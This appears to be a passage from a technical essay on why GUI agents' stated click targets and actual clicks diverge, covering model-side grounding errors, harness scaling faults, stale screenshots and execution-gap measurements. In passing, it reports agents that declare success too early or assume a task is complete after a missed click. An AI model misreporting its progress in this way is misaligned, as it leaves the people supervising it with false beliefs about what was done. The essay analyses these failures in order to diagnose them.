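Reasoning about the target before clicking sometimes makes the click more accurate and sometimes less, which suggests that the coordinates depend at least partly on the words before them. Without written reasoning, UI-TARS-1.5 scored 63.3 points lower on relational instructions than on direct ones. With reasoning, the gap narrowed to 48.7 points. A sentence such as "the link to the left of 'Side effects' is 'Interactions'" turns a relational instruction into a direct one, which the model handles much better.

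GTA1 did worse with reasoning in every condition, including the relational ones. It had been trained to output only coordinates and had no reasoning format, so *GUI-Perturbed* used the one from UI-TARS-1.5. The decline may therefore come from the unfamiliar format rather than from reasoning itself. The paper leaves open whether the output format or the reward-based training was responsible.

In a third result, *GUI-Primitives* (2026) found that prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B to break spatial instructions into steps raised accuracy by a statistically insignificant 0.5 points. The model named the spatial relation correctly in its reasoning and still gave the wrong coordinates. The only intervention that worked was drawing labels on the screen so that the model could answer with a label. *GUI-Primitives* suggests that the problem may be perception, including how the model connects what it sees to what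 it reads, though the results also seem to support a loose connection between the stated target and the coordinates. However, naming a relation such as "left of" is easier than naming the element that satisfies it, so a correct relation does not prove that the model had found the target.

To test longer reasoning, Yang and colleagues sorted answers on ScreenSpot-v2 by length and found that accuracy fell as answers grew longer, with especially large drops beyond 250 tokens. Difficult targets could also prompt longer answers, so length alone may not be the cause. They therefore trained versions of one three-billion-parameter model on the same data with and without the long reasoning. Accuracy fell sharply after training with the reasoning and only slightly after training without it.

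They then prompted the same trained models to answer either with or without reasoning. The first row for each model size shows ordinary training on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. The second adds the extra weight on actions and coordinates, and the third adds reward-based training.

| Model and training | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, mixed examples | 79.4% | 73.8% |
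| 3B, extra weight added | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| 3B, rewards added | 83.2% | 83.4% |
| 7B, mixed examples | 85.6% | 81.4% |
| 7B, extra weight added | 86.8% | 83.4% |
| 7B, rewards added | 88.5% | 89.3% |

Reasoning lowered scores by 3 to 6 points before the reward-based stage but did not lower them after it. The final differences of 0.2 and 0.8 points amount to about 3 and 10 targets out of 1,272, too few to show that reasoning helps. The 3B model still wrote an average of 206 tokens with reasoning, compared with 59 without, so a reduction in reasoning does not explain why the gap closed.

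Writing words before coordinates therefore does not always carry a penalty. The contrast with GTA1 suggests that practice at doing both matters. GUI-Libra's reward-based stage had the model write its reasoning and then click, while GTA1's training had it output only coordinates. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is not controlled, because the two also differ in other ways, including their data and starting models.

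Leaving out the reasoning would be a poor remedy in any case, because an agent needs to decide what to click as well as where. On AndroidWorld, a set of complete phone tasks, the 3B GUI-Libra model succeeded 25.2% of the time with reasoning and 18.3% without it.

In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that turning on reasoning cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on the ScreenSpot phone screens from 53.0% to 23.3% when it answered with a point, but raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 6.4% to 15.0%. They also examined 67 AndroidControl steps that Claude completed without reasoning but failed with it. In six of them, the reasoning was correct but the final response contradicted it. These agents received a text list of elements with their bounding boxes, which had almost eliminated location errors, so a model's response can still contradict its reasoning even when it can copy the coordinates.

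### A coloured square on a plain background

On real screens, it is hard to tell whether a model has misread the interface or output the wrong coordinates. So Neo and colleagues gave UI-TARS 1.5 a plain grey image, 476 by 476 pixels, with one coloured square on it, and asked it to click the square. The image divides into a 17 × 17 grid of patches, each 28 pixels wide, and the square filled exactly one patch. They tested five colours in each of the 289 positions, for a total of 1,445 images.

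The square was the only thing to click, so the task should have been easy. The model hit it in 413 images (28.6%), clicked exactly one patch too low in 837 (57.9%), and clicked two patches too low in another 76. (The paper's abstract puts the error rate at about 50%, but these counts make it 71%.) The click was therefore in the right column in nearly 92% of images, and most of the errors were vertical. This does not look like poor aim, which would scatter clicks on all sides, or a simple scaling fault in the software, which would push clicks further off as the distance from the top left corner grew and would normally affect both coordinates.

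Neo and colleagues then looked inside the model, which processes its input through a series of layers. They used three techniques:

- They read off the model's preferred digit at each layer. Its confidence rose sharply in the last two layers, even when the digit was wrong.
- They trained probes, which are simple formulas that try to recover a quantity from the model's internal values. Around layer 14, a probe could recover the square's true position to within 10 pixels on average. Probes for the position that the model would actually output were less accurate, with average errors of 16 to 20 pixels.
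- They copied internal values from a run on one image into a run on another, where the square was elsewhere, and measured the change in the first digit. Copying had a strong effect in layers 21 to 25, at the marker that opens the coordinates, and the largest effect came at the opening bracket in the last two layers.

These results suggest that the model computes the right position midway and then changes it before writing the digits. A probe on the late layers could also predict, with 80% balanced accuracy, whether the click would land one patch too low. Neo and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to click lower from real interfaces, where the clickable area often lies slightly below the most visible feature.

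The experiment provides limited evidence about mechanism. A probe can recover information that the model never uses, so an accurate probe at layer 14 does not prove that the click depends on that position. The copying test does show cause and effect, but Neo and colleagues describe it for only one pair of images. It also shows where coordinate information passes through the model, but not why the result is too low. An empty grey image is very unlike the model's normal inputs, so the one-patch error may not occur on real screens.

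The gap the study found is also different from the one in the "Notifications" example. It lies between the position the model holds internally and the digits it writes, and the study did not analyse the model's written thoughts. Either gap would produce a log with a correct description followed by a wrong coordinate. If the internal gap is the main cause, tying the coordinates more closely to the words would not be enough, because the error would occur after the model had named and found the target.

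### Icons on a wallpaper

In *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) placed distinctive icons at random on Windows wallpapers and asked two small models, ShowUI-2B and UGround-V1-2B, to locate one of them. Because they knew every icon's bounding box, they could sort answers into those inside the target, close to the target, close to another icon, or away from any icon.

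ShowUI-2B's errors commonly included both near misses and clicks far from the target. On ordinary ScreenSpot images, it hit the target 75.9% of the time, and 84.5% of its answers were either hits or within a relative distance of 0.05 from the box. About 36% of its misses were therefore near misses by that measure. But 6.1% of all answers, or a quarter of the misses, were more than 0.30 away.

The sorting rule is biased towards near misses because it checks whether a click is close to the target before it checks whether the click landed on another icon. A click on a neighbouring icon therefore counts as a near miss if the target is close enough. The click on Cancel in the earlier example would count as a near miss under any threshold above 16 pixels, whether the agent had aimed badly at Submit or accurately at Cancel.

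To tell such cases apart, Tao and colleagues examined the scores a model gives the ten possible digits. They expected that a model that has roughly located the target would also score neighbouring digits highly. If the answer is 6, for example, 5 and 7 should have the next highest scores. Their Peak Sharpness Score combines the top digit's score with the average slope on either side of it. For ShowUI-2B, it averaged 0.59 for hits, 0.54 for near misses and 0.40 for other errors. Hits and near misses did not differ significantly, and Tao and colleagues conclude that in a near miss the model has correctly identified its target.

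That conclusion goes further than the measure allows. An average slope depends only on its two ends. If the top digit has score *m* and lies between 1 and 8, their formula reduces to

PSS = *m* × (*m* − (*v*₀ + *v*₉)/2),

where *v*₀ and *v*₉ are the scores of the digits 0 and 9. The scores for 5 and 7 drop out entirely, so the measure reflects how strongly the model prefers one digit and cannot show whether the neighbouring digits came next. The values also overlap heavily, with standard deviations of about 0.3. The finding that survives is a modest one: on average, these models were about as confident in their near misses as in their hits.

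The models gave only coordinates, and the prompt for ShowUI-2B forbade any other text. Without a description to check, "correctly identified" is an inference from the click's position and the digit scores. The study therefore shows how coordinates go wrong but cannot show that they departed from a correct description.

Follow-up work supports the idea of a built-in bias. On high-resolution images, the signals that mark each patch's position become less reliable. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures* that the resulting errors lean in predictable directions rather than being random. They suggest that a model falls back on default positions when the image provides little information. The downward clicks on the grey image and the memorised positions described in *GUI-Perturbed* would both fit that pattern. A default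 position can also explain how a model describes "Notifications" correctly but clicks elsewhere, without having decided to depart from its description.

Neither the square nor the icon experiment varied the narration while holding the screenshot fixed. An experiment could do this by replacing "click Submit" with "click Cancel" in the model's output just before it writes the coordinates. If the click moved to Cancel, the narration would be controlling the coordinates on that screen. If the click stayed on Submit, the model would be choosing the location from the image and the task, regardless of the narration.

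## The view that the surrounding software misplaces the click

A model can give the right coordinates for the screenshot it received, but the click can still land on something else. The harness captures the screen, often resizes the image, converts the model's coordinates and delivers the click. A fault at any of these stages moves the click without changing the model's narration. If such faults cause many of the mismatches, better models will not remove those mismatches, because the model made no error.

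### 335 failures in 40 open-source agents

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this layer of software directly in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*. They chose 40 open-source agents from about 500 GitHub projects. Sixteen work on the web, 17 on desktops and seven on phones. The researchers collected about 2,000 problem reports about these agents, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, then reviewed the rest by hand, which left 208 candidates.

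Half of the candidates were closed reports, where the discussion and the code change showed what had gone wrong. For the open reports, the team wrote 62 tasks and ran each 20 times, recording the screen, the model's output and every tool call. They confirmed 99 defects in all. They then looked for each defect in the other 39 agents and counted every case they could reproduce, which brought the total to 335 failures. They sorted these by the stage at which the software first went wrong.

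| Stage | Failures | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the screen | 88 (26.3%) | Missing elements, targets tied to the wrong place, relevant windows left out |
| Planning the next step | 104 (31.0%) | Endless retries, too much text for the model, no stop at a security check |
| Carrying out the action | 82 (24.5%) | Malformed calls, altered parameters, a window or field that is not ready |
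| Reporting the result | 61 (18.2%) | Success reported too early, sessions that no longer exist |

Most of these failures are not mismatches. For example, an agent that keeps reopening the same menu has failed without misplacing a click. The closest category is the "target grounding error", in which the software ties a valid target to the wrong element or coordinate. It affected 15 of the 40 agents, at an average of 2.6 cases each, or about 39 failures in total. Even that category includes a case in which LaVague, a web agent, did not click a partly covered control because its centre was hidden, although other parts of it were exposed. Some real mismatches fall into other categories.

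The categories also record where a check was missing, which is not always where the error began. AppAgent, the phone agent that numbers the elements on the screen, tried to tap element 70 when the software had detected only 66. Shao and colleagues count this as a software defect because nothing confirmed that the element existed, although the model supplied the number. This fault was easy to notice because the program crashed with an error, but in 119 of the 335 failures, the agent did the wrong thing and nothing stopped it.

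The 335 is a count of reproduced failures, so it cannot be converted into a share of clicks. The sample also leans towards young projects, with 63% of the agents less than a year old. Commercial products may have better-tested code, or different faults.

### A missing factor of three

Suppose a screen measures 3840 × 2160 pixels and the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1280 × 720 before sending it to the model. A button centred at (1920, 1425) on the screen appears at (640, 475) in the image. The model correctly returns (640, 475), and the harness should multiply both numbers by three before clicking. If it omits that step, it clicks (640, 475) on the real screen, which is 1,280 pixels too far left and 950 pixels too high. A click intended for a Submit button at the bottom of a form may instead open a menu near the top of the page.

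More generally, if the screen is *s* times as wide and as high as the image, the image point (*x*, *y*) belongs at (*sx*, *sy*) on the screen. A click without scaling misses by (*s* − 1)*x* horizontally and (*s* − 1)*y* vertically. It lands too close to the top left corner, and the error grows with distance from that corner. When *s* is 3, a click at the image point (20, 10) misses by only 40 pixels horizontally and 20 vertically, so it could still hit a large menu button. The same agent would miss Submit every time. Someone who saw only a few steps might conclude that the model had trouble with forms but not with menus.

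Checking that the click lies within the screen won't catch the fault, because any point on the smaller image is also a valid point on the larger screen. The confirmation message may not reveal it either. In Anthropic's sample code, the click function reports the coordinate it was given, so its message would read "clicked at (640, 475)" whether or not a later step had scaled the click correctly.

Current documentation from Anthropic and OpenAI treats scaling as the harness's job. Both companies tell developers to keep the factor they used to shrink the screenshot and to apply it in reverse before clicking. For GPT-6 Astra, however, OpenAI recommends having the model write short programs that move the mouse, which makes the line between model and harness less clear. If the model's program resizes a screenshot and doesn't scale the point back, the mistake is the model's.

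Until recently, a developer could have a scaling fault without resizing anything, because Anthropic's service accepted oversized screenshots and shrank them before the model saw them. The limit for the Claude 4.6 models was 1.15 million pixels, and an ordinary 1920 × 1080 screenshot has 2.07 million. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls the resulting mismatch between image and coordinates the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. The company based this on internal tests and gives no figures, and it has some interest in attributing bad clicks to its customers' settings. Still, it has since changed the tool to reject oversized screenshots with an error, which alerts developers to the problem.

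Google's model, like some others, gives click coordinates on a 1000 × 1000 grid. In the documentation's example, the model returns x = 450 and y = 120, and names the search box as the target in a separate field. In the sample code's 1440 × 900 window, the click belongs at (648, 108). A harness that used the raw numbers would click 198 pixels too far left and 12 pixels too low. The guide makes this mistake easier to make because it describes the output as pixel coordinates scaled to the screen, and only tells the developer to convert from the grid in a later step.

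### Dense displays and second monitors

On many Macs, the screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system that positions the mouse. CallSphere, a software vendor, gives the example of a 2560 × 1600 display that the operating system treats as 1280 × 800. If the model correctly returns (1280, 800) for a button in the middle of the screenshot, the harness has to halve both numbers, or the pointer goes to the bottom right corner. This version of the fault is easier to notice because the clicks land too far from the top left corner and many fall off the screen.

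A developer named Emile described a similar problem on OpenAI's forum, in *How are the computer use API coordinates calculated?* The model had returned an x coordinate of 968, beyond the right edge of the browser window, and Emile asked whether a conversion step was missing. It may have been, but a model can also produce a coordinate outside the window without any error in the surrounding software.

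A second monitor can shift every click by a constant amount. If the agent works on a monitor to the right of one that is 1920 pixels wide, the harness must add 1,920 to every x coordinate. Otherwise the click lands at the matching position on the wrong monitor. This is easy to fix once found, but a developer with one monitor will never see it. Clevrr-Computer, a desktop agent in the study by Shao and colleagues, has a bug that can stay hidden in a similar way. Its software gives the model a screen size of 1920 × 1080 whatever the real size, so the agent works as intended for a developer whose screen is that size.

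Rounding can also move a click. In UI-TARS-desktop, another agent in the study, two components round halves differently. JavaScript rounds 712.5 to 713, while Python rounds it to 712. As with rounding to a grid, this matters only for the thinnest targets.

### Windows, focus and changed element lists

A click can land on the right point and still go to the wrong window. Shao and colleagues describe a case in which UI-TARS-desktop was sending a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent had minimised its main window but kept a small transparent status window on top of everything else. It typed the message, because nothing covered the text field. It then clicked on the send button, which was visible through the status window, but the operating system delivered the click to the status window and the message was never sent. The bounding-box rule would score this click as a hit, since the point lay inside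 the button.

Keyboard focus causes similar trouble for typing. One agent in the study typed a social media query before bringing the browser to the front, and AppAgent typed before selecting the chat field. In such cases the model and the software are both at fault, because the model left out a step and the software did not check for it. The harness can also make the error worse. When Google's sample code receives a typing action with a position, it clicks there, presses a select-all shortcut and Backspace, and then types. If the click fails to move the focus but the shortcut works, the harness erases whatever was in the previous field.

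Element labels avoid scaling faults, but they depend on a list that can go out of date. Suppose Submit is number 12 on a page, and a banner with one link then loads above the form. If the harness rebuilds the list before it acts on the model's answer, Submit becomes number 13, and "12" now refers to the element before it. This can happen without an error when a label is only a position in the list. If the harness ties each label to a particular element instead, the label keeps referring to that element and produces an error if the element disappears.

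### A screen that changes while the model thinks

A screenshot can also be out of date by the time the agent clicks. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) reports a mean delay of 6.51 seconds, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds, between capturing a screenshot and sending the resulting click to the operating system. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and performed 10 tasks from OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks. Ten tasks on one machine are a small sample, but the delay is long enough for a page to change.

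Most of the delay between the screenshot and the click is probably the model's working time. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that planning and reflection took 76% to 96% of the total time in one agent's tasks, while screenshots and clicks took little. A model that reasons longer before each click may therefore choose better targets but act on older screenshots.

Meanwhile, the page keeps changing on its own. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) lists scripts, timers and network responses among the causes, and notes that a browser has no operation that checks the page and clicks in one step. In the earlier example, the centre of Submit was at (940, 712). If a banner 40 pixels high loads above the form during the delay, the button moves down and now spans y = 740 to y = 764. The click at y = 712 lands above it, perhaps in the last field of the form.

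Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, define a stale action as one that was valid on the screenshot the model saw but is not valid on the screen at the moment of the click. The definition excludes clicks that were wrong from the start, so it separates stale actions from the model's own errors.

Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, tested how stale screenshots affect clicks, using a balloon that drifts across the screen. In their illustration, the agent chose the right point on its screenshot, but the click missed by 84 pixels because the balloon had moved. They compared clicks aimed at the balloon's original position with clicks that the software redirected to the balloon's latest observed position. The model call took the same time in both conditions. At speeds of 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, updating the position raised success from 0% to 100%, with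 100 trials at each speed.

This is strong evidence that outdated positions caused the misses, since the model and its speed stayed the same and only the age of the position changed. Across three tasks, the same update raised one model's success from 0% to 99–100%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B rose only from 0% to 69%, so some of its failures had another cause, possibly its own aim. Chen and Wang also distinguish two kinds of staleness. Newer information can correct the click if the screen changes before the harness commits to it, but only faster delivery would have helped if the screen changes afterward.

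Chen and Wang designed their tasks around screens that change, so we can infer little about ordinary work from their results. Su and colleagues provide a rough indication through tests of a small monitoring model that could interrupt the agent or cancel a click when the screen changed. On 100 ordinary desktop tasks, success was 66.3% without the monitor and 68.0% with it. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, it rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a gain of about two tasks. The monitor surely missed some changes, and it also altered how long the agent waited between steps, so these differences do not isolate the effect of stale clicks. But they suggest that staleness is a minor cause of failure on desktops where screens seldom change on their own.

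A harness can also take its screenshot too soon after the previous action, while the page is still loading. The model then locates the button correctly in the screenshot but clicks after the layout has shifted. Su and colleagues found that the official OSWorld scripts wait anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds after an action. Two test systems timed in *cua-speedrun* (2026) wait two seconds, and Anthropic's sample code waits half a second. Across 468 clicks in *WaitLens* (2026), the median time for an app to become ready was 6.97 seconds. Those tests used low-end phones on slow networks, where a two-second wait would usually be too short, though it may be more than enough on a fast desktop.

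### Replaying the point on the original screenshot

Developers can find some of these faults by reading the code. Shao and colleagues built a program that looks for missing checks, and in 20 further agents it found 86 of 112 known defects and raised 64 false alarms. It did worse on target grounding errors, partly because the relevant code is often spread over several files. For example, one part of a harness may shrink the screenshot while another delivers the click.

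An investigator can test an individual click by replaying it on the screenshot that the model received. The investigator marks the point that the model returned, before any conversion by the harness, although a point on a 1000 by 1000 grid first has to be converted to the image's pixels. If the mark falls inside the stated target, the model located the target correctly in that screenshot. Anthropic similarly recommends that developers overlay predicted clicks on the source screenshots. A second image, captured as the click arrives, helps to identify the fault.

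| Model's point on its own screenshot | Screen as the click arrived | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the stated target | Pointer at a different place on the page | Scaling or monitor offset |
| Inside the stated target | Pointer at the right place, but the target has moved | Stale screenshot |
| Inside the stated target | Pointer on the target, but another window took the click | Window order |
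| Outside the stated target | Any | The model's choice of point |

For an agent that uses labels, the investigator looks up the label in the saved list. If the model answered "12" and 12 meant Submit in the list it received, the model chose correctly.

The pattern of misses over many clicks can help identify a software fault, but replaying a click on the image the model received is more reliable. Scaling faults cause errors that grow with distance from a corner, monitor faults shift every click by the same amount, and stale screenshots cause misses only when something has moved. But a model can also err in a consistent direction, so its errors can resemble a software offset. UI-TARS 1.5 clicked too low on most of the plain grey images described earlier, and a replay would show the point already below the square on the model's own image. Without a replay, an unscaled click that lands 1,600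 pixels from its target looks like a location the model invented.

The test requires the image the model received. If a service has silently shrunk the screenshot, the developer's saved copy is larger than that image, and a correct point will appear to miss. The developer can check for this by replaying a series of clicks with the likely scale factors. If a single factor moves nearly all the points into their targets, the model was probably right. Screenshots taken before and after each step may not reveal timing faults, because the screen can change and change back between them. For this reason, *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) uses synchronised video to establish what happened between an agent's decisions.

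Without a replay, reports of bad clicks are hard to interpret. In *Building a Java Desktop Computer-use agent with OpenAI Responses API*, a developer complains that the model understands its task but gives the wrong locations. The developer drew a labelled grid on each screenshot and had the model name a cell, but reports that it still often chose badly. The model was at fault if the developer checked its choices against the gridded image, which would in effect be a replay. But if the developer saw only where the clicks landed, the code that turned cells into pixels could have been to blame.

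### Whether these are grounding errors at all

One could object that these cases don't belong in an account of grounding, because the model found the element it had described. An error in the scaling code isn't evidence of how well a model sees or whether the target it names determines the coordinates it outputs.

The objection is right that software can cause misplaced clicks, and this affects how to read the evidence. Benchmarks such as ScreenSpot-Pro use still images, so they leave out window order, focus and delay. A model could score 100% and still click the wrong things in a badly built harness. Researchers who count mismatches from live agents without replaying them may also blame the model for software faults. These faults need different repairs, because training a model on screenshots won't fix software that omits a factor of three when it converts coordinates.

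But a person supervising the agent has the same problem whatever the cause. The narration "click Submit" accurately describes what the model chose but not what the computer did, so a supervisor who relies on it will believe that the form has been submitted.

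## How often the stated target and the click differ

Some studies measure mismatches in single steps from recorded tasks, comparing the agent's reasoning and its action with a known correct action. Others label what went wrong in whole tasks that an agent failed. Published figures range from about 2% of steps to 70% of tasks, and much of that range comes from differences in what each study counted.

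### Scoring the reasoning and the action separately

Tests of phone agents usually check only whether the action was right. In *SAY ONE THING, DO ANOTHER?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also scored the reasoning that came before it. For each step, the dataset supplies a correct action, called the reference. Let *r* be the reference, *a* the agent's action, *c* its written reasoning and *f*(*c*) the action that this reasoning implies. The step then gets two scores:

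- Exact match (EM) is 1 if *a* = *r*, and 0 otherwise.
- Ground-truth alignment (GTA) is 1 if *f*(*c*) = *r*, and 0 otherwise.

Two actions are equal only if they have the same type, such as a click or a scroll, and matching details, such as the position of the click.

A step can be right on both scores, wrong on both, or right on only one. In an execution gap (EG), the reasoning implies the correct action but the agent does something else. In a reasoning gap (RG), the agent acts correctly after reasoning that implies a different action. Over *N* steps,

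EG = (number of steps with GTA = 1 and EM = 0) / *N*

RG = (number of steps with GTA = 0 and EM = 1) / *N*

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps with these results:

| | Action right | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning right | 60 | 15 (execution gap) |
| Reasoning wrong | 5 (reasoning gap) | 20 |

The agent acted correctly in 65 of 100 steps, 60 with correct reasoning and 5 without, so exact match is 65%. Its reasoning was correct in 75 steps, the same 60 plus 15 where the action was wrong, so alignment is 75%. Those 15 steps are 43% of the 35 wrong actions, and exact match alone doesn't separate them from the 20 where the reasoning was also wrong.

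GTA − EM always equals EG − RG, because the steps that are right on both scores (60 here) cancel out. Here both differences are 10 points. An agent with an EG of 30% and an RG of 20% would have the same 10-point difference, so the two averages cannot replace the full count.

### Results for six phone agents

Dong and colleagues tested six openly released phone-agent models from the AgentCPM-GUI, UI-TARS and GUI-Owl families on three datasets of recorded phone tasks. AITZ has 4,724 steps, AndroidControl has 10,161, and CAGUI, which covers Chinese apps, has 4,516. The models worked from saved screenshots instead of a live phone, so stale screens and covered windows could not have caused the errors.

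The UI-TARS prompt required the model to end its reasoning with one sentence naming its next action and the target element, so the reasoning of UI-TARS models should contain a stated target.

The table gives the execution gap, then the reasoning gap, each as a percentage of all steps. SFT and DPO are training methods, and 7B means seven billion parameters.

| Model | AITZ | CAGUI | AndroidControl |
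|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 3.5 / 9.4 | 2.3 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| UI-TARS-7B-SFT | 7.7 / 9.4 | 9.1 / 2.6 | 9.2 / 2.5 |
| UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 8.5 / 10.6 | 10.4 / 2.4 | 9.2 / 2.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 11.9 / 4.7 | 15.3 / 2.1 | 5.5 / 5.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 10.3 / 5.1 | 21.8 / 2.9 | 12.3 / 4.7 |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 12.2 / 5.8 | 18.3 / 2.6 | 10.4 / 6.2 |

The execution gap was larger than the reasoning gap in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset, and its median was just under 10% of steps. Dividing the execution gap by the share of wrong actions gives the fraction of wrong actions that followed correct reasoning, which ranged from 15% for AgentCPM on AITZ to 56% for GUI-Owl-7B on CAGUI.

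The contrast was sharpest on CAGUI. AgentCPM had trained on Chinese apps, and Dong and colleagues treat the dataset as unfamiliar to the other five models. Those five reasoned almost as well as AgentCPM, with alignment of 78% to 82% compared with its 85%, but only 61% to 71% of their actions were right, compared with 91% for AgentCPM. Unfamiliar screens seem to have hurt their actions much more than their reasoning, which fits the view that agents locate targets too imprecisely.

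The reasoning gap fits the view that what a model writes only weakly constrains where it clicks. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcuts learned in training, where a model goes straight from the screen to a familiar action regardless of its reasoning. These steps don't count as mismatches here because the click is right, but a model that can click correctly despite wrong reasoning can presumably also click the wrong place after naming the right target.

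### Whether larger models have a smaller gap

Dong and colleagues tested UI-TARS models with 2, 7 and 72 billion parameters on AndroidControl. They report that both gaps shrank with each increase in size, but that the execution gap was still above 10% at 72 billion parameters.

That last figure conflicts with the paper's results for the smaller models. Both 7B versions had an execution gap of about 9.2% on the same dataset, so the gap cannot shrink with size and still be more than 10% at 72B. The numbers may come from different runs, but the paper does not explain the difference.

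The GUI-Owl results are also mixed. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, the execution gap fell on CAGUI and AndroidControl but rose from 10.3% to 12.2% on AITZ. Larger models therefore seem to do better without reliably closing the gap, and the claim about 72 billion parameters needs a new measurement.

### What the execution gap includes and misses

The difficult part of the method is finding *f*(*c*), the action that a passage of reasoning implies. Dong and colleagues used AgentCPM-GUI-8B, one of the agents they were testing, to do this. It predicts an action from the reasoning, the recent history and the current screenshot. It needs the screenshot because the reasoning often contains phrases like "the confirm button below".

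This makes the test resemble the human oracle in SeeAct, with a model in place of the people, and the substitution can bias the result in both directions. Because the evaluator sees the screen, it may work out the right action even when the agent's reasoning was too vague to identify it. The method then counts that reasoning as correct, which inflates the execution gap. But the evaluator also has to place the click itself, and if the target is a tiny icon, both it and the agent may miss. The step then counts as wrong on both scores even though the agent named the icon correctly, so the method is most likely to overlook mismatches on the smallest targets.

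To check the evaluator, Dong and colleagues sampled 1,800 steps, 200 for each of three models on each dataset. Two people independently judged whether the reasoning implied the reference action, and could mark a step undecidable. The researchers kept the 1,431 steps on which both gave the same yes or no. On these, the evaluator's judgments matched theirs about 86% of the time overall, and between 77% and 94% depending on the model and dataset. The 369 discarded steps were probably harder to judge, so the evaluator's accuracy on all steps may be lower.

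An evaluator error rate of 14% is large compared with an execution gap of 10%. In the 100-step example, suppose the evaluator mislabels 14% of the reasoning in every cell of the table. The execution gap loses about 2 of its 15 steps and gains about 3 from the 20 that were wrong on both scores, so it barely changes. The reasoning gap rises from 5 steps to nearly 13, because about 8 of the 60 fully correct steps move into it. On CAGUI, however, five of the models had reasoning gaps of only 2% to 3%, so the real errors can't have been spread this evenly. The accuracy figures don't show whether the evaluator more often rejected correct reasoning or accepted wrong reasoning. The largest execution gap, 21.8% for GUI-Owl-7B, also comes from a combination where the evaluator was right only 79% of the time.

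AgentCPM evaluates its own reasoning, which could make it look unusually consistent. Its execution gaps on AITZ and CAGUI are the smallest in the table, but its reasoning gaps on those datasets are among the largest. On AITZ, the evaluator also agreed with people less often about AgentCPM's reasoning than about any other model's. The evaluator was clearly not just repeating its earlier clicks, though some favouritism remains possible.

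Even with a perfect evaluator, the execution gap would include errors other than missed clicks. Clicks make up 54% to 72% of the steps in these datasets, and the rest include scrolling, typing, pressing keys and ending the task. For example, an agent that concludes in its reasoning that the task is finished but then scrolls has an execution gap, though it hasn't missed a target.

Some gaps are between two actions that would normally do the same thing. In one example, an agent was trying to leave the health section of the New York Times app. In its reasoning, it planned to click the back button in the top left corner of the screen, but it then pressed the phone's back key, which was the reference action. Dong and colleagues count this as a reasoning gap. If the reference action had been to click the on-screen button, the same behaviour would have been an execution gap.

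The reference can also exclude sensible alternatives. Another agent, looking for the best-rated table lamp on a shop's site, decided to close a discount pop-up first. The reference action was a click elsewhere, near the top of the screen, so the method marked both the agent's reasoning and its action as wrong. If the agent had also missed the pop-up's close button, the method would not have recorded the mismatch. The recording errors that Yang and colleagues found in AndroidControl add to the problem.

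Under the position rule, a click can count as an "exact match" even if it is some distance from the reference point. In one example counted as fully correct, the click was 50 pixels below or above that point. Some tolerance is reasonable because a button covers many points, but with a fixed distance, a click on a neighbouring button can also count as correct.

Because of these problems, the execution gap is a rough indicator. It shows that small phone agents often reason their way to the right action and then produce a different one, but not that they miss a correctly named target on a tenth of their clicks.

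### GPT-5.4-mini's failures on whole tasks

Choi and colleagues used a definition much closer to a mismatch. They studied GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld and a random sample of 50 web tasks from a benchmark called WebForge. In each failed task, an AI judge looked for four kinds of failure:

- Cognitive failure: the agent misunderstood the task or its own progress.
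- Visual state misunderstanding: the agent misread the screen, for instance by believing that a closed menu was open.
- Hidden operation blindness: the agent did not find a command that was out of sight, such as one inside a menu.
- Grounding error: the agent intended the right visible target and a suitable type of action, but the action missed.

The judge could assign a grounding error only if the agent named the correct target in its reasoning. If the agent had aimed at the wrong element, the failure belonged in another category.

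The judge found a grounding error in 87 of the 316 OSWorld tasks (27.5%) and 35 of the 50 WebForge tasks (70.0%). These percentages include successful tasks, which received no labels. Among the about 261 OSWorld tasks that ended in failure or partial success, one in three had a grounding error. Leaving out the successful tasks makes little difference on WebForge, where the agent completed only one task.

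A task could receive several labels, and most did. On OSWorld, the judge also found cognitive failures in 82.6% of tasks, misread screens in 73.1% and hidden operations in 67.1%. Some of the tasks counted in the 27.5% rate might therefore have failed even with better clicking. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to stream a video in the VLC media player. It reached the right dialog, missed the Play button and assumed that the task was complete. The missed click is a grounding error, and the false belief is a cognitive failure. The agent could have recovered from the miss by checking the screen.

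Choi and colleagues suggest that the WebForge rate is higher because web pages are dense with small targets. That is plausible, since accuracy falls as targets get smaller. But the sample had only 50 tasks, so the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 81%.

Under its instructions, the judge can also label failures that the model did not cause as grounding errors. One example of a grounding error in the instructions is an agent that says it will click the close button and clicks repeatedly without closing the dialog. This would look the same if the window were covered or the control were unresponsive. The tasks ran in live software, and the labelling procedure does not require checking the click against the screenshot that the model received.

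### What extra screenshots did to the clicks

In the same study, Choi and colleagues found that grounding errors can increase when an agent receives more information. They gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from earlier, related tasks as a form of memory. Success on OSWorld rose slightly, from 18.3% to 20.4%, and the agent misread the screen a little less often. But the share of tasks with grounding errors rose from 27.5% (87 tasks) to 36.1% (114 tasks).

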